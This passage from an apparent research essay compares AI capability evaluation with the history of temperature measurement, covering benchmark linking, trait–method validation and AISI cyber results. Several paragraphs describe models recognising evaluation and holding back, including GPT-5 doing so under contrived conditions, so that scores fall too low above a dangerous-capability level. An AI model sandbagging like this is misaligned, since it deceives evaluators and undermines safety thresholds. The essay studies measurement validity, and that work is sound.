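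The apparent pace of progress depends on which models are included and where the trend is split. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. With only the public models, one can still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise advanced at the same rate, but this is much harder to argue when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the previous one, depending on where the company split the trend.

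Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive because it ignores what drives progress. It could be too high if growth in training compute slows, or too low if AI systems speed up AI research. The shape of the curve can matter more than its present slope. A system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system is coming, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR notes in its January post that there is little data on when or how sharply this would happen. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that one assumption can move the arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

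## When one measuring method fails and another takes over, is it still the same quantity?

Once a test becomes too easy for models, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one and link the two. They then have to justify using the same capability term for both. People who measured temperature had the same problem, because mercury freezes in extreme cold and boils in extreme heat, so they needed other instruments there. They worked on the problem for more than a century, and some of their early estimates were wrong by thousands of degrees.

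### Three thermometers that disagree

The trouble began within mercury's own range. A thermometer maker could mark 0 at the level of the liquid in melting ice and 100 at its level in boiling water, then divide the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the two marks but not in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, gives these readings:

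| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

We can't decide which thermometer liquid is right by comparing its readings with the true temperature, because we learn the temperature from thermometers. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. To get a temperature from the height of a liquid, we need the law that relates the two, but to test that law, we would already have to know the temperature. Epoch's index has a similar problem, since a different set of benchmarks could give a third model a different score even with the same two models as fixed points.

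In 1772 the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find the right liquid for thermometers. On his scale, water boiled 80 degrees above melting ice, so he expected equal amounts of water at those two temperatures to mix to 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. His test assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. De Luc had no independent way to check that assumption, and the chemist John Dalton rejected it.

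In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault devised a test that needed almost no theory: checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When his air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 °C and one made of crystal read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C, so Regnault chose air. Their agreement rules out a kind of error that mercury thermometers had, though it doesn't prove that air expands evenly as it gets hotter.

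### Frozen mercury and shrinking clay

On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120 °F. According to NYU's slides on the book's next chapter, the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, which happens at about −40 °F. The thermometer still showed a number, so Gmelin couldn't tell from the reading that it had stopped working.

In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point as −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, in which heat at the junction of two metals produces an electric current. He had compared the thermocouple with an air thermometer at very low temperatures. Six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree of his result. This agreement is much better evidence than any of the instruments could provide alone, because an electric current, a gas and a liquid are unlikely to go wrong by the same amount at the same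 temperature.

Mercury boils at 357 °C, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln. In 1782 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood introduced a gauge that used small pieces of clay, which shrink permanently in a hot fire. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains that an unheated piece fitted the widest part of a gap in a brass gauge, and a fired piece fitted a narrower part. Darling's *Pyrometry* reports that Wedgwood found this much more reliable than the most experienced workman's eye, and that the gauge had no serious rival for forty years.

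The gauge was good enough for comparing one kiln with another. But people wanted to know what Wedgwood's degrees meant in Fahrenheit, and his scale started at red heat, which was already too hot for mercury. He bridged the gap with silver, whose expansion he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. His result was:

temperature in °F = 1,077 + 130 × degrees Wedgwood

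Cast iron melted at 130 on Wedgwood's scale, which the formula converts to 17,977 °F. Chang's table gives the modern figure as 2,100–2,190 °F. Sources differ on what the scale implied for wrought iron. *The Measurement of High Temperatures*, an old engineering paper, gives 21,637 °F, against an accepted value of 2,770 °F. Chang's table gives 23,665 °F for soft iron, against 2,700–2,900 °F today. In both, Wedgwood's figure is roughly eight times the modern one.

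Wedgwood had given each of his degrees far too large a value and assumed without good evidence that clay shrinks evenly. The chemist John Frederic Daniell's *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids* (1830) describes Guyton de Morveau's attempt to correct the scale. Guyton compared the clay with the expansion of platinum, but only up to the melting point of antimony. He cut the value of each degree from 130 °F to 62.5 °F and assumed that the clay kept shrinking evenly at higher temperatures. This gave 8,696 °F for cast iron, still about four times too high. His correction also put red heat at 517 °F, below the melting point of lead, although lead melts without glowing.

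Daniell used the expansion of platinum to measure the melting point of cast iron and got 3,479 °F. Clément and Desormes had got 3,164 °F from the amount of ice that hot iron could melt, and Daniell hadn't known about their result. The agreement was strong evidence against Wedgwood. But both figures were too high by about 1,000 °F or more, so two methods with little in common could agree fairly well and both be wrong.

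### Four views of what the instruments measure

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges broke down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), also by Chang, describes the view he published in 1927, that a concept means no more than the operations we use to measure it. Different operations therefore define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. On this view, measuring a street with a ruler and measuring the distance to a star with light involve two concepts of length. Bridgman allowed one name for both if their results agreed wherever both operations worked, but only for convenience.

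The main objection to this view, which the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised, is that asking whether a measuring method is valid becomes pointless. If reading a mercury thermometer defines a kind of temperature, Gmelin's −120 °F was correct by definition. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an endless number of separate concepts and no simple account of nature. Bridgman later admitted that his statement about meaning, taken out of context, went too far. If his view were applied strictly to AI, Astra's abilities in the Standard harness and in the Provider Adapter would be two different capabilities, and evaluators couldn't ask which score was the better measure of either.

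A conventionalist would choose one thermometer and declare it correct, either arbitrarily or because it makes the laws of heat simplest. An arbitrary choice doesn't help when the thermometer's liquid freezes or boils, because people then have to choose another thermometer, and the first choice gives them no reason to think the new one measures the same quantity. Simplicity does give them a reason, but only if they already know the laws in the new temperature range, and they need a thermometer to find those laws.

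Realists hold that temperature has one true value in any given situation, which thermometers measure more or less accurately. This fits the way people talk about mistakes like Gmelin's. The objection to realism is the problem of nomic measurement. Even if a true value exists, nobody can compare a thermometer with it directly, and De Luc's experiment shows how easily an attempt to do so relies on another untested law.

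Chang is more interested in how people extend a concept than in which instrument is correct from the start. He points out that temperature already meant something in the kiln before anyone could measure it there. People knew that things got hotter the longer they stayed in the fire and that hot objects cooled in cold air. Daniell used this kind of knowledge against Wedgwood, whose figures put silver's melting point at about four and a half times red heat. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, without the extra fuel needed to reach Wedgwood's temperature.

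On Chang's account, a new method therefore has to fit whatever the concept already means in the new range and agree with the old method where both work. After that, the methods can correct one another. Regnault used mercury thermometers for a small correction inside his air thermometer, which was safe because their errors had little effect there. Chang argues that the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were individually no better established than Wedgwood's, but had the advantage of agreeing with each other.

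The main objection is that methods can agree and still be wrong, as happened with the two figures for cast iron. The problem is worst where most of the methods have stopped working, because there are no others left to check a result against.

### When only one instrument is left

Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, presents this question as a sceptical problem. Suppose an old pressure gauge works up to 100 units and a new one up to 200. They agree up to 100. Above that, the new gauge registers only 60% of any further increase, so it reads 160 when the pressure is 200. Comparing the two gauges will never reveal the fault, because it appears only where the old gauge doesn't work. An elicitation gap that starts to grow above a certain level of capability has the same pattern.

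Real instruments can fail this way. A spring gauge may give different readings at the same pressure depending on whether the pressure has been rising or falling. Bridgman observed that this effect can be negligible at low pressures but become increasingly important at high ones.

More careful calibration doesn't solve the problem. Jalloh draws on the philosopher Eran Tal's point that we can treat a difference between two instruments as an error only if we already assume that both measure the same quantity. Once we have corrected the instruments on that assumption, their agreement isn't independent evidence for it. Jalloh accepts that measurement involves some circularity of this kind, but he wants at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

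He finds it in dimensional analysis. In mechanics, a quantity's dimension is a combination of mass (M), length (L) and time (T), and both sides of a physical equation must have the same dimension. Pressure is force divided by area, so its dimension is M/(LT²). A column of mercury measures pressure through this equation:

pressure = height × density × gravitational acceleration

The dimensions on the right are L, M/L³ and L/T², which multiply to M/(LT²), the dimension of pressure, so the column passes the check. Without gravitational acceleration, the right-hand side would have the dimension M/L² and couldn't be a pressure, even if it rose and fell with pressure in every experiment.

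Jalloh's main example is Bridgman's gauge for very high pressures, which used the electrical resistance of mercury. Resistance falls as pressure rises, but pressure also changes the reading by squeezing the glass that holds the mercury. Bridgman's first equations were curves fitted to his data, and he warned against using them far beyond the pressures he had tested. To make the gauge more general, he had to separate the two effects, which meant finding out how much different materials compress.

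In a 1923 paper on the compressibility of metals, Bridgman considered a theory by the physicist Max Born that explained the compression of crystals by electric forces between atoms. If the theory also held for metals, their compressibility should depend on the charge of an electron, e, and the distance between atoms, δ. Compressibility is the inverse of pressure, so its dimension is LT²/M. The dimension of e² is ML³/T², which gives:

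dimension of δ⁴/e² = L⁴ ÷ (ML³/T²) = LT²/M

Two quantities usually aren't enough to produce a given dimension, since there are three basic dimensions to match. Bridgman therefore took the match as evidence that the theory applied to metals. Jalloh argues that the match also supports correcting the gauge for compression, and that this support is independent because the calculation uses no details of how the gauge works.

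This only partly answers the sceptic. Jalloh acknowledges that matching dimensions are necessary but not sufficient for two methods to measure the same quantity. Energy and torque, for example, have the same dimension but are different quantities. The check also can't detect a reading that is merely too low, because the gauge that reads 160 instead of 200 still reads in units of pressure. Jalloh says sciences without a system of dimensions will need another source of independent support.

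### Do AI tests meet the same conditions?

An argument like Chang's for treating two AI tests as measures of one capability would need these premises:

1. Both tests work on some of the same models, and they agree about those models.
2. The tests' errors have different causes.
3. Something besides agreement connects the capability in the new range with the capability in the old one.
4. Models don't change their behaviour because someone is measuring them.

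Benchmarks of similar difficulty usually overlap, because some models score well away from the floor and ceiling on both. Benchmarks as far apart as WinoGrande and FrontierMath have to be connected through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, as Wedgwood used the expansion of silver to connect his clay pyrometer to the mercury thermometer.

A small mistake in connecting two measuring methods can cause large errors further up the scale. Daniell calculated that, judging by the melting point of iron, each of Wedgwood's degrees should have been worth about 20 °F instead of 130 °F. The difference is 110 °F at one Wedgwood degree above red heat and 14,300 °F at the melting point of cast iron. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon carries a similar risk when they extend it from hours to weeks.

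The models in the overlap also tend to be weaker than the ones evaluators most want to measure. Two coding tests may agree on models for which people can still demonstrate the tasks and check the work. Once stronger models reach the ceiling of the easier test, only the harder one can tell them apart. If elicitation starts to fail at that point, evaluators can't detect it from the tests' earlier agreement. This is the same problem that Jalloh raises about gauges.

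Regnault's more modest check, whether instruments of the same type agree, is easy to apply to AI tests. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fail it because they differ by 37 points. The harness affected the scores much as the glass around the mercury affected the readings of Regnault's thermometers.

AI tests are much less independent of each other than Pouillet's instruments were. They often use the same harness, and models may have seen questions from many of them in training. Designers of new tests also look at the same models when deciding what to include. Suppose each of two tests has a 20% chance of badly underestimating a strong model. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so is 4%. If every such failure comes from a harness they share, the chance is 20%, and the second test provides no protection.

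METR's time horizons and Epoch's index are more independent of each other than two ordinary benchmarks are, because only Epoch infers difficulty from AI scores. But both depend on how well models perform when tested, so a harness that fails to retain earlier work could lower a model's results on both.

Temperature eventually had its greatest advantage on the third premise. Lord Kelvin based a scale on how heat engines convert heat into work, a process that doesn't depend on the substance in the engine. Darling explains that thermometers filled with gases such as hydrogen or air come close to this scale, which finally gave physicists a reason to prefer gas thermometers beyond their agreement with one another.

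Theory also helped above about 1,550 °C, the limit of the gas thermometer when *The Measurement of High Temperatures* was published. Beyond that limit, engineers could measure the energy a hot object radiates. For a perfect radiator, this energy rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature multiplies the energy by 16. *The Measurement of High Temperatures* calls this extrapolation justified because physicists derived the law from thermodynamics, but still recommends checking it against gas thermometers as their range increases.

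Researchers currently have no theory of AI capability from which to show that two methods measure the same quantity. Physicists derived the radiation law from thermodynamics, but Epoch's link function is an assumption that researchers can't derive from an account of what capability is.

Dimensional analysis also can't establish whether two methods measure the same quantity. Like Bridgman's first equations, Ho and colleagues' formula for the time horizon in minutes, e^(3.69C − 4.58), is a curve fitted to data. The 4.58 would become 8.67 if we measured the horizon in hours. We can give the formula the right dimension by writing it as about 0.6 seconds × e^(3.69C), but we could do the same with dollars or kilograms in place of seconds, so passing the check doesn't show whether the formula is right. METR's own formula is dimensionally consistent because it compares one length of time with another,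 but the time a person needs to copy a table has the same dimension as the time needed to repair software.

According to Chang, people could start extending the temperature scale without a finished theory because they had rough knowledge like Daniell's about silver. AI evaluators similarly know that more training usually improves a model and that a task is at least as hard as any task it includes. If a scale's results repeatedly contradicted such facts, it would deserve suspicion, as Wedgwood's did. But a fire heats silver in much the same way at 500 °F as at 1,500 °F, whereas developers keep changing how they train models. More training may therefore improve a different mix of abilities at the top of the scale than lower down, as seems to have happened with reasoning models.

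Temperature is least helpful as a comparison for the fourth premise. A cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea, but physicists can calculate that effect and reduce it with a smaller thermometer. Unlike the tea, a model can recognise that it is being measured and behave differently according to what people will do with the result. Under contrived conditions, GPT-5 sometimes held back. Developers also train new models with existing benchmarks in mind, which has no equivalent in temperature measurement.

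This also weakens the evidence from independent tests. The mercury Pouillet was measuring gave his instruments no shared source of error, but a model may hold back on two tests even if they have different designers, questions and harnesses. It might do so only above some level of a dangerous capability, in which case both tests would be accurate in the range where evaluators can check them and give scores that are too low above that range.

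## What evidence would justify keeping one name for a capability across the range?

Scientists kept the name "temperature" for measurements from frozen mercury to molten iron because different instruments agreed and a theory eventually connected them. AI evaluators have no such theory. When a new model passes every old reasoning test and does well on much harder ones, they must decide whether "reasoning" is still the right word for what the new scores measure. Four recent proposals offer different grounds for that decision.

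### The same relations to other capabilities

Freiesleben wants researchers to write down what a capability is related to before building a test for it. He favours Cronbach and Meehl's network account, and for reasoning he borrows the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. The theory has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, are at the bottom, and broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle. A general factor at the top accounts for the correlations between the capabilities.

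Once researchers have a network, they build a benchmark for each task and check it against other benchmarks of the same task. They then combine the task scores into a weighted average for each capability and check whether the capabilities correlate as expected from the network. For example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results conflict with the network, researchers have to change the benchmarks or the network.

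Freiesleben holds that revising the network of relations around a capability changes the meaning of its name. Suppose reasoning correlates with working memory among mid-range models but not among the strongest ones. An evaluator who revises the network to fit the strongest models is then using "reasoning" in a new sense. Freiesleben thinks evaluators should often suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who always blamed the benchmarks could keep the old name whatever the results were.

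Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however large, because they don't show that an attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a capability without them fails a necessary condition. Borsboom also doubts that psychologists' networks are rich enough to pick out one construct unambiguously. Freiesleben answers that researchers can give a language model as many extra tests as they like, which they can't do with people. This works less well at the top of the range, because estimating correlations takes many models as well as many tests, and there may be only a handful of models at the frontier.

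### The same response to harder tasks

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define a capability as a disposition, a stable property that consists in what a system would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever hits it, because it would break if somebody hit it hard enough. To measure fragility, people vary the force and see when glasses break. To measure arithmetic in the same way, evaluators would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and record how often the system gets the right answer. They would be estimating this function:

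p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour (a correct answer), π is the set of features of the task and its setting, and θ is the set of properties of the system. The result is a curve instead of a single score, but evaluators can summarise it, for example by the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds reliably.

Evaluators have to define the demands before they look at any AI results. Voudouris and colleagues complain that AI researchers who use item response theory usually don't, and instead infer a question's difficulty from how often systems fail it. Adding or removing systems therefore changes the measured ability of the others. Benchmark averages are no better. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone who tests a cup of tea with eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, finds that five react, and announces that the tea has a temperature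 of 62.5%. Hotter tea sets off more indicators, but the percentage depends on which indicators were used and can't be extended to anything hotter.

On this account, a capability can keep one name across the range if the same task demands limit performance at both ends. Suppose a mid-range model fails more often as arithmetic problems get more steps, while a stronger model handles any number of steps but fails when the numbers are long. "Arithmetic" would still describe the tasks, but a scale based on the number of steps would not measure what limits the stronger model.

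Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from propensities, which vary with incentives instead of task demands. This distinction is useful when a model may be holding back, because evaluators can keep a task the same and change only the apparent consequences of a high score. If the success rate changes, the low scores were at least partly due to inclination. If it doesn't, the model may have been trying all along, or it may not have believed the new consequences were real.

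Nobody knows which features make a task hard for an AI system. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in both mathematics and cybersecurity, and reply that finding those features is the central scientific problem. They point out that early thermometer makers had wrong theories of heat but made progress because they stated their assumptions openly enough to correct them. That is a good defence of the research programme, but a weaker one of their claim that such measurements would extend to tasks beyond human ability or too dangerous to test. They compare this to estimating a material's strength without breaking it, but engineers can do that because they have broken other samples of the same material.

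### The assumptions behind a score

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score already depends on a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. A simple average relies on classical test theory, in which a score is true ability plus random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Item response theory accounts for each question's difficulty. Other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills and specify which ones each question requires.

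Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same answers, from seven open models on eight tasks, to see how much the choice of theory matters. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way. But one model was equally accurate on two tasks, and item response theory produced a lower ability estimate for the task with easier questions. The two skill-based theories produced different estimates of social reasoning. Under one, only weak social reasoning could explain failures at recommending films. Under the other, a lack of world knowledge could also explain them, and the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning.

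For AI systems, Jo and Wilson add several terms to the classical equation:

score on a question = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Those who test people can often treat the middle three terms as noise. In AI systems these effects are systematic, so adding more questions with the same setup doesn't average them out. In this equation, an elicitation gap is a negative effect of settings or context. If the gap grows with ability, it also violates the classical assumption that error is unrelated to ability, and equal differences in score no longer mean equal differences in ability.

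Jo and Wilson want evaluators to fill in an Evaluation Card. It records what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions still hold under other plausible theories.

Some researchers would say that none of this matters as long as a benchmark predicts deployment failures, safety incidents or user satisfaction. Jo and Wilson agree that real-world performance is the final test, but they argue that an explicit theory makes clear what a score is predicting, and that unclear inferences can hide failures and inflate confidence. Their argument is convincing when the outcomes haven't happened yet, because evaluators then have only the theory to go on. But a card records assumptions without testing them, so two teams could record opposite assumptions about the elicitation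 gap that both fit the same scores.

### Doing without the word

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis recommends replacing general talk of capability with specifics wherever possible. For example, someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at incidents, insurance premiums, catalogued software vulnerabilities, cyber evaluations and practitioners' testimony. Each of these is murky, but several are concrete, and none requires a unit of capability. For AI in general, he thinks economic measures are the least bad summary, because it is much easier to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why a score of 300 on Epoch's index would.

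Lewis still keeps the word "capability", because a measure of it can be a bad one, which would be impossible if the word meant only whatever people chose to measure. It would plainly be wrong, for example, to measure how happy a childhood was by the money spent on birthday presents, or musicianship by how fast someone can play the notes. People can recognise these as poor definitions even though they can't define a happy childhood or musicianship exactly.

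A government that waits for incidents learns about a dangerous capability only after somebody has used it. Lewis's list also includes evaluations, which can provide specific evidence earlier, such as "completed this simulated attack". But that result matters only because the model could probably attack other networks, and that inference is a claim about capability. Specific outcomes are therefore better used to check capability claims than to replace them.

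### Separating a capability from the method that elicits it

Whichever proposal they prefer, evaluators need to know how much of a score comes from the capability and how much from the elicitation method. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) describes how to separate the effects of trait and method in psychological tests. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they developed this approach partly to provide the practical procedure that Cronbach and Meehl's network lacked.

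Campbell and Fiske regard every test as a union of a trait and a method, because both affect the scores. Researchers can't separate the two with one trait or one method. They have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a table. Good measures then meet four requirements:

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
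2. They correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods researchers use.

Many published measures failed. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In an experiment on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger in a different apparatus. Anyone who saw only the wheel data might have concluded that hunger and thirst were almost the same drive.

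In an AI version of the matrix, capabilities replace traits, and the methods are ways of eliciting them, which should be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different ones validity. Comparing two wordings of a prompt in one harness therefore tests little more than reliability. Comparing prompting in one harness with fine-tuning in another comes closer to testing validity. Scoring formats are also part of the method, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared format could predict agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject.

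What counts as method depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske note that one tester may want to eliminate a habit of answering that another wants to measure as a trait. For a customer who buys a model together with its harness, the harness is part of the capability.

### When the correlations reverse

Suppose evaluators measure two capabilities, planning and memory, by two methods, prompting and fine-tuning. They compute the correlations separately for mid-range models and for the strongest ones.

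| Correlation | Mid-range models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| One capability, two methods | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Two capabilities, one method | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Among mid-range models, planning scores from prompting and fine-tuning share 72% of their variance (0.85 squared), while planning and memory scores from the same method share 30%. Among the strongest models, these figures are 12% and 56%, so a score is more closely tied to the method that produced it than to the capability it was meant to measure. The third requirement therefore fails, and there is little support for calling both the prompting and fine-tuning scores "planning".

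A narrow range of scores could produce exactly the same reversal, though, without any change in the capabilities or the methods. The variance of each score has three sources: real differences in the capability, the quirks of the method (which help some models and hurt others), and chance. Suppose the amounts are as follows, in squared points:

| Source of variance | Mid-range models | Strongest models |
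|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85 | 8.1 |
| Method | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Chance | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 100 | 23.1 |

Planning and memory are also related to each other. The part of the capability variance that they share is 41.6 in the middle range and 4.0 at the top, or about half in both groups. The correlations follow:

one capability, two methods: 85 / 100 = 0.85, then 8.1 / 23.1 = 0.35

two capabilities, one method: (41.6 + 13.4) / 100 = 0.55, then (4.0 + 13.4) / 23.1 = 0.75

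The only difference between the groups is that the strongest models are closer together in real capability, with a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 9. The effects specific to each method are no larger for these models, but they determine most of the ranking. In this case "planning" is still a good name for what the tests measure, although the results can't be used to identify which of the strongest models is best at it.

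Evaluators can test which explanation is right by measuring disagreement in points as well as correlations. In the narrow-range case, the gap between a model's two planning scores has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points in both groups. If the strongest models' scores were as widely spread as those of the mid-range models, a correlation of 0.35 would require a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would show that the two methods' scores agree less closely for the strongest models. This comparison works only on tests where the strongest models score well below the maximum, because scores near the maximum can't differ by many points.

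Small samples also make the correlation imprecise. With ten models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.80. Pooling the strongest models with mid-range ones would enlarge the sample and raise the correlation, but mostly because both methods can tell a mid-range model from a strong one. The higher correlation would be little evidence that the methods agree among the strong models.

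The correlations in the matrix can reveal that a method distorts the ranking of models, but not that every method underestimates them by the same amount. If both methods underestimate every strong model by 20 points, the correlations among those models stay the same.

### Evidence for keeping the name

Because no single check covers everything, evaluators should look for several kinds of evidence and decide beforehand what would count against the name.

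| Evidence for one name | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The old and new tests agree about models that both can measure | They rank those models differently by more than chance would explain |
| Independent methods agree about models above the old test's ceiling | Methods that agreed below the ceiling disagree above it, and a narrow range of scores doesn't explain why |
| Rankings stay the same when elicitation changes | A new harness, a larger budget or fine-tuning reverses clear leads |
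| Scores predict outcomes that nobody has yet seen | Predictions fail for the strongest models, or do no better than release dates |
| The same internal mechanism produces success on easy and hard tasks | Disabling the mechanism ruins performance on easy tasks but not on hard ones |

Agreement between methods where their ranges overlap is the easiest evidence to get, and disagreement there weakens the case for one name. But agreement in the overlap provides little evidence about stronger models. Agreement above the old ceiling is the most direct evidence, provided the methods are independent.

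Stable rankings support the order of the models but not the size of their scores, since a new harness could add 30 points to every model without changing their order. Evaluators would then have good reason to keep the capability's name, but also to distrust any score reported without a description of the harness.

Predictions are most convincing when evaluators write them down before testing. Evaluators who follow Voudouris and colleagues could predict a model's success rate on tasks with more steps than any it has attempted, then run those tasks. An accurate prediction would support the scale as well as the single name. Predicting outcomes outside the tests is more useful to most people but provides less evidence about the construct. Lewis remarks that football analysts can find statistics that predict wins without capturing what it is to be good at football.

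Evidence about mechanisms is the hardest to obtain. As Freiesleben notes, researchers have so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a disposition doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind it, just as people could tell which materials were fragile without knowing why. So the lack of a known mechanism shouldn't count for much against keeping one name. Even two different mechanisms might deserve one name if they led to success and failure on the same tasks.

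### The case of cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on short, self-contained cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. It reports the short-task results as time horizons, like METR's but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

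In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but the suite was too easy for them. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. AISI keeps the limit to make models comparable, and says that this understates what they can do.

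The longer tests, called cyber ranges, simulate attacks on small corporate networks that have no active defences and that the attacker has already entered. In April, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one range. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

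Models near the top on the short tasks can also complete the 32-step range, which is some evidence that both measure one capability. The results barely test whether both rank models in the same order. Mythos Preview is slightly ahead of the other model on both, but if the two models were equally good at the range, a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Both models do worse on the range, but it may simply be harder, so their lower scores don't justify using two names. Two names would make sense if a model were clearly better than its rivals at short tasks and clearly worse at network attacks.

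The range also provides evidence above the short tasks' ceiling, since it still separates success from failure where the short tasks hardly do. But it isn't an independent method in Campbell and Fiske's sense. AISI ran both tests, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens on the range, 40 times the limit on a short task. Because both the task and the budget changed, we can't tell which one explains a difference in results. AISI does plot steps completed against tokens spent, so it could at least compare models on the range at the short tasks' budget.

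Elicitation clearly affects the size of the differences between models. AISI thinks performance on the range would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. On the six longest short tasks, removing the token limit closes the only gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. A horizon therefore has to be quoted with its token budget, although these results don't show clear leads reversing.

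The evidence about outcomes outside the tests is thin. AISI says its results don't show how these capabilities would perform against defended, real-world systems. Defenders report significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, a kind of testimony on Lewis's list. A more independent method is to measure how much AI helps people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this kind, with 157 participants, that AISI commissioned. It ended in January 2026, before AISI reported on either of the two strongest models, so it can't be used to check their results. This method also has its own method effect. Voudouris and colleagues warn that the results of such trials depend even more on the participants' skills and motivation than on the AI system.

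As for mechanisms, none of the examples that Freiesleben gives concerns cybersecurity.

### Four verdicts, and what each means for a safety threshold

Under a capability-based safety threshold, a developer must add safeguards, or stop, once a model can do a certain thing. If the threshold is an 80% cyber horizon of eight hours, what the developer must do in practice depends on which of four conclusions the evidence supports.

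Keeping both the name and the scale requires agreement between independent methods above the old ceiling, and evidence that elicitation works about equally well for weaker and stronger models. A measurement of eight hours would then mean the same thing for every model, and a model measured at four hours would be one doubling below it. Regulators could use the distance to the threshold to plan ahead. No published cyber results justify keeping both for the strongest models.

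**Keeping the name but stating the elicitation protocol** suits a capability whose tests rank models in the same order but give scores that depend on the setup. The threshold then has to include the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts, as in "eight hours with 2.5 million tokens per task". This option fits AISI's limited horizons for models that the suite can still measure. A model below such a threshold has been shown to fall below it only under that protocol, and an attacker may use a larger budget. If the budget stays fixed while models learn to use larger ones, the threshold becomes more lenient every year even though nobody has changed it. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore say who updates the protocol and when.

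Evaluators should split a capability into separately named parts when different methods agree about each part but the parts rank models differently. "Cyber capability" might become "finding vulnerabilities" and "carrying an attack through a network", each with its own threshold. A combined score can hide a danger. A model that scores 90 on one part and 20 on the other averages 55, which is below a threshold of 60, although it may be extremely good at something harmful. After a split, regulators also have to decide whether crossing one threshold is enough to require safeguards. It should be if either part can cause serious harm alone.

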